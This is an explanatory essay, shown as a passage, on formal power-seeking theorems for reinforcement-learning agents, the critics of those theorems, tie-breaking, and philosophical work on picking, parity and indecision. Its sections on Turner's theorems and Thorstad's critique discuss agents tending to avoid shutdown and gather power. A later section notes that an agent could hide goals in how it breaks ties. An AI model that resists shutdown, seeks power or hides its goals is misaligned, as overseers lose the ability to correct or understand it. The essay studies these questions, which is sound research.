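The distribution D represents uncertainty about the reward function, and the word "some" accounts for ties. If R makes three actions optimal, all three count. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the optimality probability is therefore the chance that a belongs to A*(s), and these probabilities can add up to more than 1 across the available actions.

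Suppose that the agent in the garden may also stay where it is, that the episode never ends, and that one of the nine cells, chosen at random, pays 1 for every step the agent spends there. From the top-left cell, its best first moves are:

| Cell that pays | Number of cells | Optimal first moves |
|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 1 | stay |
| Rest of the top row | 2 | right |
| Rest of the left column | 2 | down |
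| The other four | 4 | right, down |

"Right" and "down" each have an optimality probability of 6/9 and "stay" has 1/9, for a total of 13/9. An agent goes right with probability 6/9 if it always prefers "right" in a tie, 4/9 if it tosses a fair coin, and 2/9 if it always prefers "down". All three ways of breaking ties are optimal for all nine reward functions, so the optimality probability is only an upper limit on how often an optimal agent takes an action.

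### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

If D contains only one reward function, every optimality probability is 0 or 1. In the main example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. A reward placed only at the entrance to the left room makes "left" optimal with probability 1 and "right" with probability 0. Moving the reward to the other entrance reverses the result. Neither result shows a general tendency, because each depends entirely on the chosen reward function.

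To get a general claim, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with rearranged versions of itself. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by permuting which states get which rewards. If three states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 it has three, and with three equal rewards it has one. The orbit of a distribution D comes from applying each permutation to every reward function in D.

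Now let f₁(D) and f₂(D) be two quantities to compare, such as the optimality probabilities of "right" and "left". The statement that f₁ is at least f₂ for most distributions means that, for every D,

(number of orbit members D′ with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)) ≥ (number of orbit members D′ with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′))

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which orbit members abstain if the two quantities are equal. "Most" can therefore mean a narrow majority among a few voting members, or even a draw. The nine reward functions in the garden form one orbit. The quantity for "right" is larger in two of them, the quantity for "down" is larger in two others, and the quantities are equal in the remaining five. Each move is therefore optimal at least as often as the other in this sense.

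The comparisons are also pairwise. If "right" beats "left" for most members of the orbit, and "left" beats shutdown for most members, the two majorities may contain different members. But when D assigns rewards to states independently and from the same distribution, permuting the states does not change D, so the orbit has one member and the inequality holds for D.

### The permutation argument

Suppose an agent can go left to a state x, where it stays forever, or right to a state y, where it can either stay or move on to a state z and stay there. The right branch contains a copy of the left one, since staying at y differs from staying at x only in the state's label.

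For any reward function that makes "left" optimal and "right" not, staying at x is worth more than every option on the right, including staying at y. Swapping the rewards of x and y also swaps the values of staying at each. "Right" is then worth at least as much as "left" was before, while "left" is worth only what staying at y was before, so "right" is strictly better.

Swapping twice restores the original, so a swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each orbit member for which "left" is better therefore has its own partner for which "right" is better, so "right" is better for at least as many members as "left". The extra option z can make "right" better for more of them. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 and γ = 0.9, "right" is better for four of the six permutations.

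The general proof by Turner and colleagues uses visit distributions. Relabelling both the states an agent visits and their rewards with the same permutation φ leaves the value f·r unchanged. "Right" can therefore match "left" whenever some φ made up only of swaps turns every visit distribution available on the left into one available on the right. The theorem also requires that no other action leads to the states beyond the fork, so that a swap cannot change the value of a third choice. The result holds at every discount factor.

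The same swap works for power, which Turner and colleagues define as the average optimal value of a state across D, leaving out the reward for being there already:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Turner and colleagues show by counterexample that this definition of power does not guarantee that optimal agents tend to seek it. In a small environment with independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. This can happen because power is an average, so a large gain under a few reward functions can outweigh a small loss under many.

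### Destinations without routes

Exact copies are hard to find in the discounted case because the timing of every visit has to match. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for agents that maximise average reward. It compares sets of possible long-run outcomes, each described by the share of time the agent spends in each state. If one set contains a copy of another, and the sets do not overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes that matter, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set.

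Under average reward, all routes to the same end tie. Suppose the bottom-right corner of the garden gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. An agent that ends there has an average reward of 1 whether it follows the edge, tramples the flowers, or walks a hundred laps of the garden first. The theorem can predict that an agent ends in the corner, but not whether it tramples the flowers on the way.

Turner and colleagues make the same point about a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay at that exact spot for ever, since there are many other places to stay, but they may well pass through it. An agent cannot pass through shutdown, because it can never leave that state, so a tendency not to end in shutdown is a tendency never to enter it. An agent whose best final state is shutdown can still delay it for any finite time without lowering its average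 reward.

### Pac-Man with and without ties

In Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, the arcade game Pac-Man is reduced to three final outcomes. The player can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the orbit is:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
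| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Survival wins in four of six cases because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. Nothing here depends on tie-breaking. With utilities of 1, 1 and 0, everything does:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Optimal outcomes | Ties go to death | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
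| 1 | 1 | 0 | death, cherry | dies | dies half the time |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | death, apple | dies | dies half the time |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | cherry, apple | survives | survives |

An agent that breaks ties toward death dies in two of the three cases, which reverses the tendency, and it gives up no utility by doing so. The 2021 theorem still holds for this orbit because it concerns which actions are optimal. Survival is optimal in all three cases and death in two, so survival is the only optimal action in the one case without a tie.

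The reversal can be much larger. Suppose there are N outcomes, one of which is death, and m of them tie for best. Death is among the best in a fraction m/N of the reward functions in the orbit, so an agent that favours death in ties dies in that fraction of cases. An agent that picks uniformly at random among the best outcomes has an average chance of death of (m/N) × (1/m), or 1/N, whatever m is. If 90 of 100 outcomes tie for best, the first agent dies 90% of the time and the second 1%.

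If utilities are drawn from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero and the two agents would almost surely behave alike. But a pass-or-fail reward produces many ties, and a statement about "most" members of *every* orbit must also cover the orbits of such rewards. A version of the theorem that describes agents' behaviour therefore needs an assumption about how they break ties.

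### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli prove a theorem about behaviour. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that a decision rule with setting θ, such as a utility function, picks an outcome in the set A. A setting favours B over A if it makes B more likely than A. The rule is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. By the same pairing argument as at the fork, at least as many settings in every orbit then favour B as favour A. If there are n such permutations and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings favour B. In Pac-Man, one can swap death with the cherry or with the apple, so at least twice as many settings favour survival as favour death.

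The rule need not maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli work out four rules for the utilities 10, 5 and 0:

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick with probability proportional to exp(utility) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

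The last rule, satisficing, creates ties by design because it treats every outcome above the threshold as good enough. It chooses among those outcomes at random, which keeps death from winning any vote.

For an agent that maximises utility and breaks ties at random, Turner and Tadepalli define

FracOptimal(X | C, u) = (number of best options in C that belong to X) / (number of best options in C)

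where C is the set of available options and u is the utility function. For the utilities 1, 1 and 0, survival scores ½, ½ and 1, so it wins one vote to none with two abstentions. They prove that the tendency holds for FracOptimal in general, provided that the larger set contains copies of the smaller and that the permutations leave C as a whole unchanged.

"At random" here means uniformly over distinct distributions of outcomes, so the result depends on which options count as distinct. In the original garden, an agent crosses the flowers more often if it chooses uniformly among the shortest paths than if it chooses uniformly among the deterministic optimal policies.

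Turner and Tadepalli's broadest result covers all "EU-determined" rules, where EU stands for expected utility. The output of such a rule depends only on the expected utilities of the options being assessed and of the options in the full menu, counting repetitions but ignoring names and order. Suppose death and the cherry each have utility 1 and the apple has utility 0. An EU-determined rule must choose death and the cherry with equal probability, because both have utility 1 in the same menu, {1, 1, 0}. A rule that always breaks ties in favour of death chooses death with probability 1 and the cherry with probability 0, so it is not EU-determined. For the same reason, the only EU-determined rule that always picks a best option is the one that picks uniformly among the best options.

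The rule that favours death also fails the retargetability test. It selects death for two utility functions in the orbit and survival for the third. No permutation can map both of the first two to the third, because permutations always map different utility functions to different ones.

An ordinary argmax that breaks ties by returning the first index is a rule of this kind whenever the program lists outcomes in a fixed order. If death is first on the list, the argmax returns death in every tie that includes it. Shuffling the list before each choice would make the argmax behave like FracOptimal.

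### From decision rules to training

Designers usually train a network with rewards rather than giving an agent a utility function to maximise. Turner and Tadepalli therefore apply retargetability to the whole training process, with the reward settings as input and the trained policy's behaviour as output. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The agent's reward at the end of an episode depends on which items it holds, and permuting the reward means swapping the values assigned to different item types.

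DQN, an early deep learning agent, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so changing the reward cannot retarget it to the other rooms. A better algorithm might learn to reach a sword three rooms away. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if it stays in the first room for a key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values would make it leave for the sword. They suggest that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable, and speculate that sufficiently advanced ones will produce power-seeking agents for most reward settings.

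The argument assumes that every type of item has its own positive value. Turner and Tadepalli explain that this excludes constant rewards, under which they would expect the inductive bias of training to keep the agent in the first room. So when all outcomes tie, they expect training to favour the *smaller* set of outcomes. The same reversal occurs in the Pac-Man example, but there it comes from an explicit rule rather than a learning algorithm.

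The choice of what to permute matters too. Suppose the agent dies unless it first climbs down a ladder. If rewards attach to the five possible first actions, most permutations favour an action other than "down". If rewards attach to later outcomes, most permutations favour climbing down, since most outcomes require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, and less useful to anyone who wants an agent to accomplish things.

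Turner has since become more sceptical of the link between the theorems and real systems. The 2022 paper already warns that it is loose to call reward functions goals, because rewards in training change a network's parameters without necessarily becoming what the network pursues. In May 2023 Turner described the 2021 line of argument as technically correct but of no practical relevance to alignment, writing that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. This criticism applies less to the 2022 theorem, which doesn't assume optimality, but someone would still have to show that a given training process is retargetable. For Montezuma's Revenge, the argument relies on reasoning about what algorithms can explore, and no one trained agents on the permuted rewards to check it.

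### What a count of permutations can support

In the best-known criticism, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems establish only a much weaker tendency to keep options open. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, because they want other things as well. The theorems also define power as just the ability to achieve whatever goals D contains. If D contains only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power, as Turner and colleagues themselves observe.

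The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Thorstad's objection applies more strongly to people who cite the theorems as proof that it would.

A deeper disagreement concerns the word "most". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. The left or the right room is better under other members of its orbit, but the agent doesn't have those values and has no reason to consult them. Thorstad calls this the "motivational inertness" of permutations.

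That is correct about a single agent whose values are settled. The count can still matter to an observer who doesn't know the agent's values, but only if the observer has grounds for treating the permutations as about equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition weights every orbit member equally, and that designers try to specify good reward functions and so are more likely to pick some members than others. Suppose designers who want shutdown to be the best outcome succeed in making it so 95% of the time. Then at least 95% of optimal agents with no ties will accept shutdown, even though survival is still optimal under four of the six permutations of 10, 5 and 0.

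Thorstad illustrates the problem with someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the four acts have different moral values, 18 of the 24 possible rankings put a harmful act first, but nobody concludes from this that a decent person will probably harm her. Defenders of the theorems can answer that people acquire decent values through a long process that AI training may fail to reproduce. That is a claim about how hard alignment is, and it needs evidence from outside the theorems.

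Assuming that simpler reward functions are more likely does not by itself show that the likely ones are harmless. If a short program computes a harmless reward function, a slightly longer one can compute the same function with two outcomes swapped, at least when the swap is easy to describe, and the result may be harmful. Favouring simple reward functions also gives weight to ties, which have none under a continuous distribution. The simplest reward function is constant, and it makes every action optimal. An observer who expects simple rewards therefore has more reason to ask how the agent breaks ties.

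Another objection concerns how the theorems divide the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. One could then make agents safe very easily, by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour, and the argument about shutdown loses its basis too.

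Suppose Pac-Man's "game over" screen comes in ten colours, and each counts as a separate outcome. Ten of the twelve outcomes are now deaths, so if all twelve have different utilities, death is optimal in five sixths of the permutations. An agent that doesn't care about colour gives the ten screens equal utility. Permuting utilities across all twelve outcomes breaks that equality and so describes agents that do care. Permuting only the values of "death", "cherry" and "apple" restores the original result, in which survival is optimal in two thirds of the permutations. Turner and Tadepalli do something similar when they permute the values of items in Montezuma's Revenge, but this requires knowing which features of the world an agent cares about.

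Thorstad also doubts that trained systems have anything like randomly permuted values. The language model GPT-4o refused, and gave moral reasons, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, but it does suggest that training on human text makes some orderings of outcomes far more common than others. That is enough to undermine the assumption that all orderings should get equal weight.

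### Random goals and overlapping options

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what follows if an agent's goals are random. He finds that instrumental rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and give it more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias toward preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. A bias toward keeping choices open need not threaten people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity could close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

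In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the convergence thesis without relying on MDPs. Tarsney's "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules none out in advance and gives probability zero to utility functions that rank every outcome equally. The agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties uniformly at random. In the simplest sense Tarsney considers, one position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power.

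The tie-breaking assumption does real work in this proof, even for continuous utilities. Suppose one door leads to a choice between outcomes a and b, and another door to a choice among a, b and c. Outcome c is the best with probability 1/3, and then the agent needs the second door. Otherwise its favourite lies behind both doors and they tie. The agent's chance of choosing the door with more options is:

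| How the agent breaks ties | Chance of choosing the larger set |
|---|---|
| Toward the larger set | 1 |
| Fair coin | 2/3 |
| Toward the smaller set | 1/3 |

These ties have positive probability because they come from two options sharing an outcome, rather than from two outcomes happening to have equal utility. The theorem about the fork allows two branches to share outcomes. It concerns only which actions are optimal, so when the two doors tie, both count as optimal.

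A stronger definition of power removes the dependence. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes then strictly prefers the larger set, and Tarsney proves that a random agent chooses it with probability 1. Money, energy and computing power might come close to expanding an agent's options in this way, since they help with most goals.

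The two definitions also differ in what the agent will risk or sacrifice for more power. As Tarsney notes, an agent that strictly prefers more power will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it. An agent that can reach its favourite outcome through either door may choose the door with more outcomes behind it if it breaks the tie at random, but it won't risk or sacrifice anything to do so.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so both definitions rarely apply exactly. Tarsney shows that no notion of power favoured by most goals can rank every pair of options, so many choices cannot be predicted without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power becomes more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because it then gives up few possibilities in exchange.

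## Indifference, incomparability and choosing without a reason

Turner, Tadepalli and Tarsney all consider agents that pick at random among their best options. Philosophers have long asked whether it can be rational to take one option when there is no reason to prefer it to another. Their usual illustration is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that starves midway between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to go to one rather than the other.

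### Rescher's case for random selection

Jean Buridan, a 14th-century French philosopher, held that when two courses seem equally good, the will can only suspend judgement until circumstances change. Later writers used the donkey to mock this view. *God's problem of multiple choice* (2005) mentions less drastic versions of the puzzle, with two roads of equal length, two equally appealing ladies of the court or two fresh dollar bills.

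In *Choice Without Preference*, Nicholas Rescher (1960) argues that it can be rational to use a method of selection even when there is no reason to prefer the item it selects. His example is a choice between two dollar bills. If you know exactly the same things about both, any reason for taking one is equally a reason for taking the other. You still have a reason to take one of them, since leaving both is worse. You can pick one at random without believing that it is the better one.

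Otto Neurath had reached a similar conclusion in 1913. According to *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass* (Stoeltzner, 2001), he thought that several options can be equally rational in both science and society, and that the only rational strategy is then ultimately to toss a coin. He called the refusal to admit this "pseudorationalism".

The argument shows that a random draw is reasonable, but not that it is the only reasonable method, since always taking the bill on the left works just as well. Rescher also calls random selection fair, which matters when people have competing claims to something. *Decision-Time for the Donkey*, an economist's commentary, replies that although a coin toss may leave nobody with grounds for envy beforehand, people do complain about their luck afterwards. Shao (2025) defends the coin toss in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* by arguing that it has a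 psychological benefit that other arbitrary methods lack.

### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced the standard vocabulary in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). You choose an option when you take it because you prefer it, and you pick when you are indifferent among several options, would rather have one of them than none, and take one.

Their best-known example is a supermarket shelf of identical soup cans. A shopper who wants soup for dinner has a reason to take a can, but that reason applies equally to every can on the shelf, so it doesn't explain why they take one particular can. Perhaps they take the first one they see. Seeing it first would then be a cause of their taking it, but it need not be their reason.

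Picking doesn't require identical objects, as Pettigrew explains in a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collection *Normal Rationality*. It is enough that the differences are unknown or don't affect the value of the options, so picking needn't be rare even if Leibniz was right that no two things are exactly alike. Sunstein writes in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people may pick even in the voting booth, and that government officials sometimes should, because picking is easier than choosing.

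One might doubt that anyone ever picks without a reason, since even a shopper who follows a rule has a reason for taking the leftmost can. But a rule to take the rightmost can would have served equally well, so the shopper may have picked the rule. Tossing a coin raises the same problem, because someone has to decide which can goes with heads. A sceptic can reply that there is always a hidden reason, such as an unconscious liking for the left. That is hard to disprove, but the shopper's taking a can is not evidence of a hidden reason.

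Some economists of the Austrian school reject picking for a different reason. Mises Daily defends Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard by arguing that people can feel indifferent, but that it makes no sense to say a choice was based on indifference. If "preferring" a can just means taking it, the claim is true by definition, and we can't infer from it whether the shopper would have minded getting the next can along.

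Pettigrew points out that tie-breaking rules can also have substantive reasons behind them, as the presumption of innocence does. When the evidence for and against a defendant is evenly balanced, the court acquits, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A coin toss would be wrong because the two verdicts are not equally good even when the evidence is balanced.

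### The small-improvement test

A person who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or unable to rank them. One way to tell the difference is to improve one option slightly. Anyone who likes money will choose a dollar bill plus a penny over an identical dollar bill alone. But someone who prefers neither a career in law nor one in philosophy may still have no preference when the salary in law is slightly higher. In that case, the two careers were not equally good to begin with.

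Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa and later to Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Let A and B be the original options and A+ a slightly improved version of A.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

A value function that gives each option a single number cannot represent this pattern. If neither A nor B has the higher number, then u(A) = u(B). Since u(A+) > u(A), we also have u(A+) > u(B), which contradicts the third line. Under such a function, having no preference between two options always means they are tied, and any improvement to one of them breaks the tie.

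Several value functions together can represent it. Suppose law scores 10 for salary and 4 for interest, while philosophy scores 4 and 10. Someone takes two ways of weighing salary against interest seriously, and ranks one career above another only when both agree:

| Career | Salary 60%, interest 40% | Salary 40%, interest 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Law with a small raise | 7.66 | 6.44 |
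| Philosophy | 6.4 | 7.6 |

Law with the raise scores higher than law without it under both weightings, but whether law scores higher than philosophy depends on the weighting, with or without the raise. Law would rank first under both weightings only if its salary score rose above 13.

The difference between indifference and incomparability matters when choices come in sequence. Someone who picks freely between unranked options may swap law with the raise for philosophy, and then philosophy for law without the raise. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they leave the person with a worse job than they started with. If philosophy and law without the raise were tied, an agent with a single value function would refuse the first swap.

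Chang uses a taste example to answer the objection that one career is better, or the two are equally good, and we just can't tell which. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but still not better than the coffee. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation here, because it is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. The example does require you to notice the improvement, though. If you can't taste an added grain of sugar, the sweeter tea does not taste better to you than the original, so the second line of the argument is false.

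Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging particular cases. A legal career starts out worse than a philosophical one, and its salary is raised until law is better. If one dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one, there must be a salary at which law is neither better nor worse. The careers cannot be exactly equal at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make law worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar raise would take law from worse to better.

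### Chang's case for parity

Most philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang argues that this conclusion follows only if two comparable things must be related in one of three ways: the first is better, the first is worse, or they are equally good. She proposes a fourth, being "on a par".

The main argument for it compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that neither is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative either. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a terrible sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is much more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang claims that one small change of this kind cannot make two comparable artists incomparable. Working back up the series one step at a time,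 we conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

Chang accepts that the claim about small changes has exceptions. Suppose we can't weigh one person's wellbeing against another's, and one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10), where the numbers give two people's wellbeing, are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than the first outcome, so a small change has made the outcomes comparable. Chang therefore limits the claim to cases where we can weigh the relevant considerations against one another.

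The argument resembles an old fallacy, which concludes that nobody can become rich by gaining one pound at a time, because one pound never makes the difference between being rich and not being rich. The mistake comes from the vagueness of "rich". Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative" in the way that a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald". We could settle by decree whether the man counts as bald, and nothing substantive would remain in dispute. In later work, Chang maintains that any such decree about a hard comparison would leave open how the two items compare.

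Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that Mozart and Michelangelo may be definitely incomparable, while it is vague where in the series of sculptors comparability with Mozart begins. We would then expect it to seem that a single small change never matters, even though many small changes do. If there is a sharp point, Chang's claim about small changes is false, so someone who believes in such a point has no reason to accept the claim. Either way, Chang's argument should not persuade anyone who thinks the two artists are incomparable. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, raises a similar concern about begging the question.

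Elson acknowledges that this does not refute parity. It also leaves the small-improvement argument intact, so a single value function remains inadequate whether such options are incomparable or on a par. *Parity, interval value, and choice*, also by Chang, argues that giving each option a range of values instead of a single number cannot represent parity either.

Chang thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable, so parity would make justified choice possible in hard cases where incomparability would rule it out. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) examines why arbitrary picking seems wrong in such cases. Few people would be content to pick a career the way they pick a can of soup, even if they had run out of reasons for preferring one career to another.

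### What a selection reveals

Economists often infer preferences from choices. Someone who takes a when they could have had a′ may prefer a, but they may also have been indifferent and had to take something. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, therefore distinguishes behavioural preference, which is the option a person would select, from cognitive preference, which is the option they like at least as much as the other. Danan assumes that people always select an option they strictly prefer, but makes no assumption about what they select when indifferent.

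Confusing selection with preference can lead to bad policy. Suppose one person strictly prefers a to a′, while another is indifferent between them but happens to select a′. Moving from a′ to a would benefit the first person without making the second worse off. A planner who treats every selection as a preference would see a conflict of interests and might block the change.

Danan develops a test, suggested by Leonard Savage in 1954, that adds a small sum of money to the option a person did not take. Any bonus, however small, will make the person switch if they were indifferent, but a small enough bonus will not if they strictly preferred the option they took.

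Suppose that a shopper always takes the basket with the most fruit and, when the totals are equal, the one with the most apples. The shopper takes two apples and a pear over one apple and two pears, but switches if the second basket gains even a sliver of pear. This behaviour fits at least three accounts of the shopper's tastes:

- They care about the total first and about apples second.
- They care only about the total, and taking more apples is just how they break ties.
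- They don't care about fruit at all, and every selection is a pick.

Danan proves that, under two further assumptions, only one set of tastes fits a given pattern of behaviour. Preferences must be continuous, so that they don't reverse abruptly when options change very slightly, and for any option there must be a slightly different one that the person likes more. In this example, only the second account satisfies both. But a shopper who really cares about apples as a secondary matter would behave in exactly the same way, so the behaviour doesn't rule out this possibility without the assumption of continuity.

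The gardener could use Savage's test on an agent that always keeps to the edge of the grid. If a reward of 0.001 for entering the flower bed makes the agent walk over the flowers, avoiding them was worth less than 0.001 to it, and perhaps nothing. With people, too, the test can only show that any preference is weaker than the bonus, because no real sum of money is infinitely small, as Danan notes.

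Danan also assumes that people can compare every pair of options. Someone who can't rank law and philosophy might pick law, and pick it again when philosophy comes with an extra dollar. The test would then wrongly record a strict preference for law. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment designed to separate indifference from indecision. The models it tested explained the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well. On average, indifference accounted for up to 19% of all possible comparisons. Models in which people can't rank every pair fit 22% of subjects best.

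### Buridan's Principle

Even if either option would do and no reason is needed to pick one, choosing can still pose a physical problem. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) argues that no device can guarantee to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuously varying input.

Put one bale of hay at position 0 and the other at position 1. Let A_t(x) be the donkey's position at time t if it starts at x, and suppose that it stays at a bale once it gets there. Then

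A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1

If A_t(x) varies continuously with x, it cannot jump from 0 to 1, so some starting positions must leave the donkey between the bales at time t. This is true for every t, including the time when the donkey starves.

In a simple model, the donkey moves away from the midpoint at a speed proportional to its distance from it. A starting distance d then grows to d·exp(kt), where k sets the speed. The donkey is still between the bales at time t if

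d < ½ exp(−kt)

The range of starting positions that leave the donkey undecided after time t therefore has width exp(−kt), as a fraction of the distance between the bales. If k is 1 per second, the width after ten seconds is about 0.0045% of that distance. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

A rule such as "go left if you can't decide" doesn't solve the problem, because the donkey must then decide whether it can't decide. Lamport makes the same point about a driver at a railway crossing who plans to stop whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross. For some arrival times, the driver will hesitate over whether the situation is clear, possibly until the car is on the track.

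Randomness can stop anyone from deliberately starving the donkey by placing it at exactly the wrong point, just as tiny vibrations knock a ball off a knife edge. It can't rule out accidental starvation, because a vibration that moves one donkey away from the point of indecision can move another onto it. If the starting position is itself random, Lamport argues, vibrations are as likely to prolong indecision as to end it. Tossing a coin doesn't guarantee a decision either, since the coin might land on its edge.

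With good circuit design, the chance that a device is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short wait can make it negligible. If there is no deadline, the device can wait until it has decided. A driver heading for a tree can stop before hitting it and then take as long as necessary to choose a side. The choice could take arbitrarily long, but a very long delay is extremely unlikely.

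Engineers met this problem when computers had to respond to signals from other devices. A signal that arrives while the computer is checking for it can produce a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 1. Lamport thinks some early systems probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Modern computers allow extra time for the decision.

An argmax over stored numbers avoids the problem because each stored bit already has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, so the program can compare the numbers and apply its tie-breaking rule in a bounded number of steps. If the numbers come from a sensor, the problem can still arise earlier, when a circuit converts the continuous signal into digits.

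## Whether values screen off goals from acts

An agent that picks between tied actions doesn't need a reason for its pick, but it may have one, and someone who knew the reason could predict the agent better. This conflicts with the argument that once we know an agent's Q*, learning about its goals cannot improve our predictions, because the goals have already had their effect on Q*. If this argument were right, values would *screen off* goals from acts. X screens off Y from Z when Y gives no further information about Z to someone who already knows X. For example, someone who knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the chance of a storm by looking at a barometer.

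With G for the agent's goals, the claim is

P(a | s, Q*, G) = P(a | s, Q*)

"Goals" has to include aims that the reward function leaves out, or the claim is almost trivial. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the action, and an observer knows the discount factor and the transition rule. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summing over the next states s′

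Q* therefore already determines the whole reward function, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove as part of a more general theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It remains open whether anything else the agent wants can affect what it does.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. **Optimality.** The agent takes only actions in A*(s).
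2. **Sufficiency.** Q* fixes which actions are in A*(s).
3. **Independence.** Given Q*, the way the agent selects from A*(s) does not depend on its goals.

Sufficiency is true by definition, since A*(s) contains the actions with the highest Q*, while optimality is an idealisation. Together they imply that every action outside A*(s) has probability 0, whatever the agent's goals are, so Q* screens off goals from the optimal set. If that set has only one member, Q* also determines the act. At a tie, optimality and sufficiency imply only that the probabilities of the tied actions add up to 1. Without independence, the agent's goals could still affect how that total is divided. With k tied actions, knowing the goals could give up to log₂ k bits of information about the act. In the flower-bed grid, that is at most one bit in each of the four tied cells and none elsewhere.

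Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually takes independence for granted by assuming that tie-breaking carries no hidden information. Skalse and colleagues explicitly make a stronger assumption, that the policy depends only on the optimal action sets. Otherwise, they point out, an agent could encode its entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability with which it takes one tied action over another. The same digits could encode a goal that Q* leaves out, and every action the agent took would still be optimal. Skalse and colleagues call such schemes pathological, but a much more ordinary agent can also break the assumption.

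### A coin, a habit and a wish

Consider three agents in the original grid, with the flowers in the centre cell. All three have the same Q* and always act optimally.

One agent tosses a fair coin at every tie, so it crosses the flower bed half the time. Learning that it loves or hates flowers would not change this prediction, so independence holds. Independence would also hold with a biased coin, as long as the bias didn't vary with the agent's goals.

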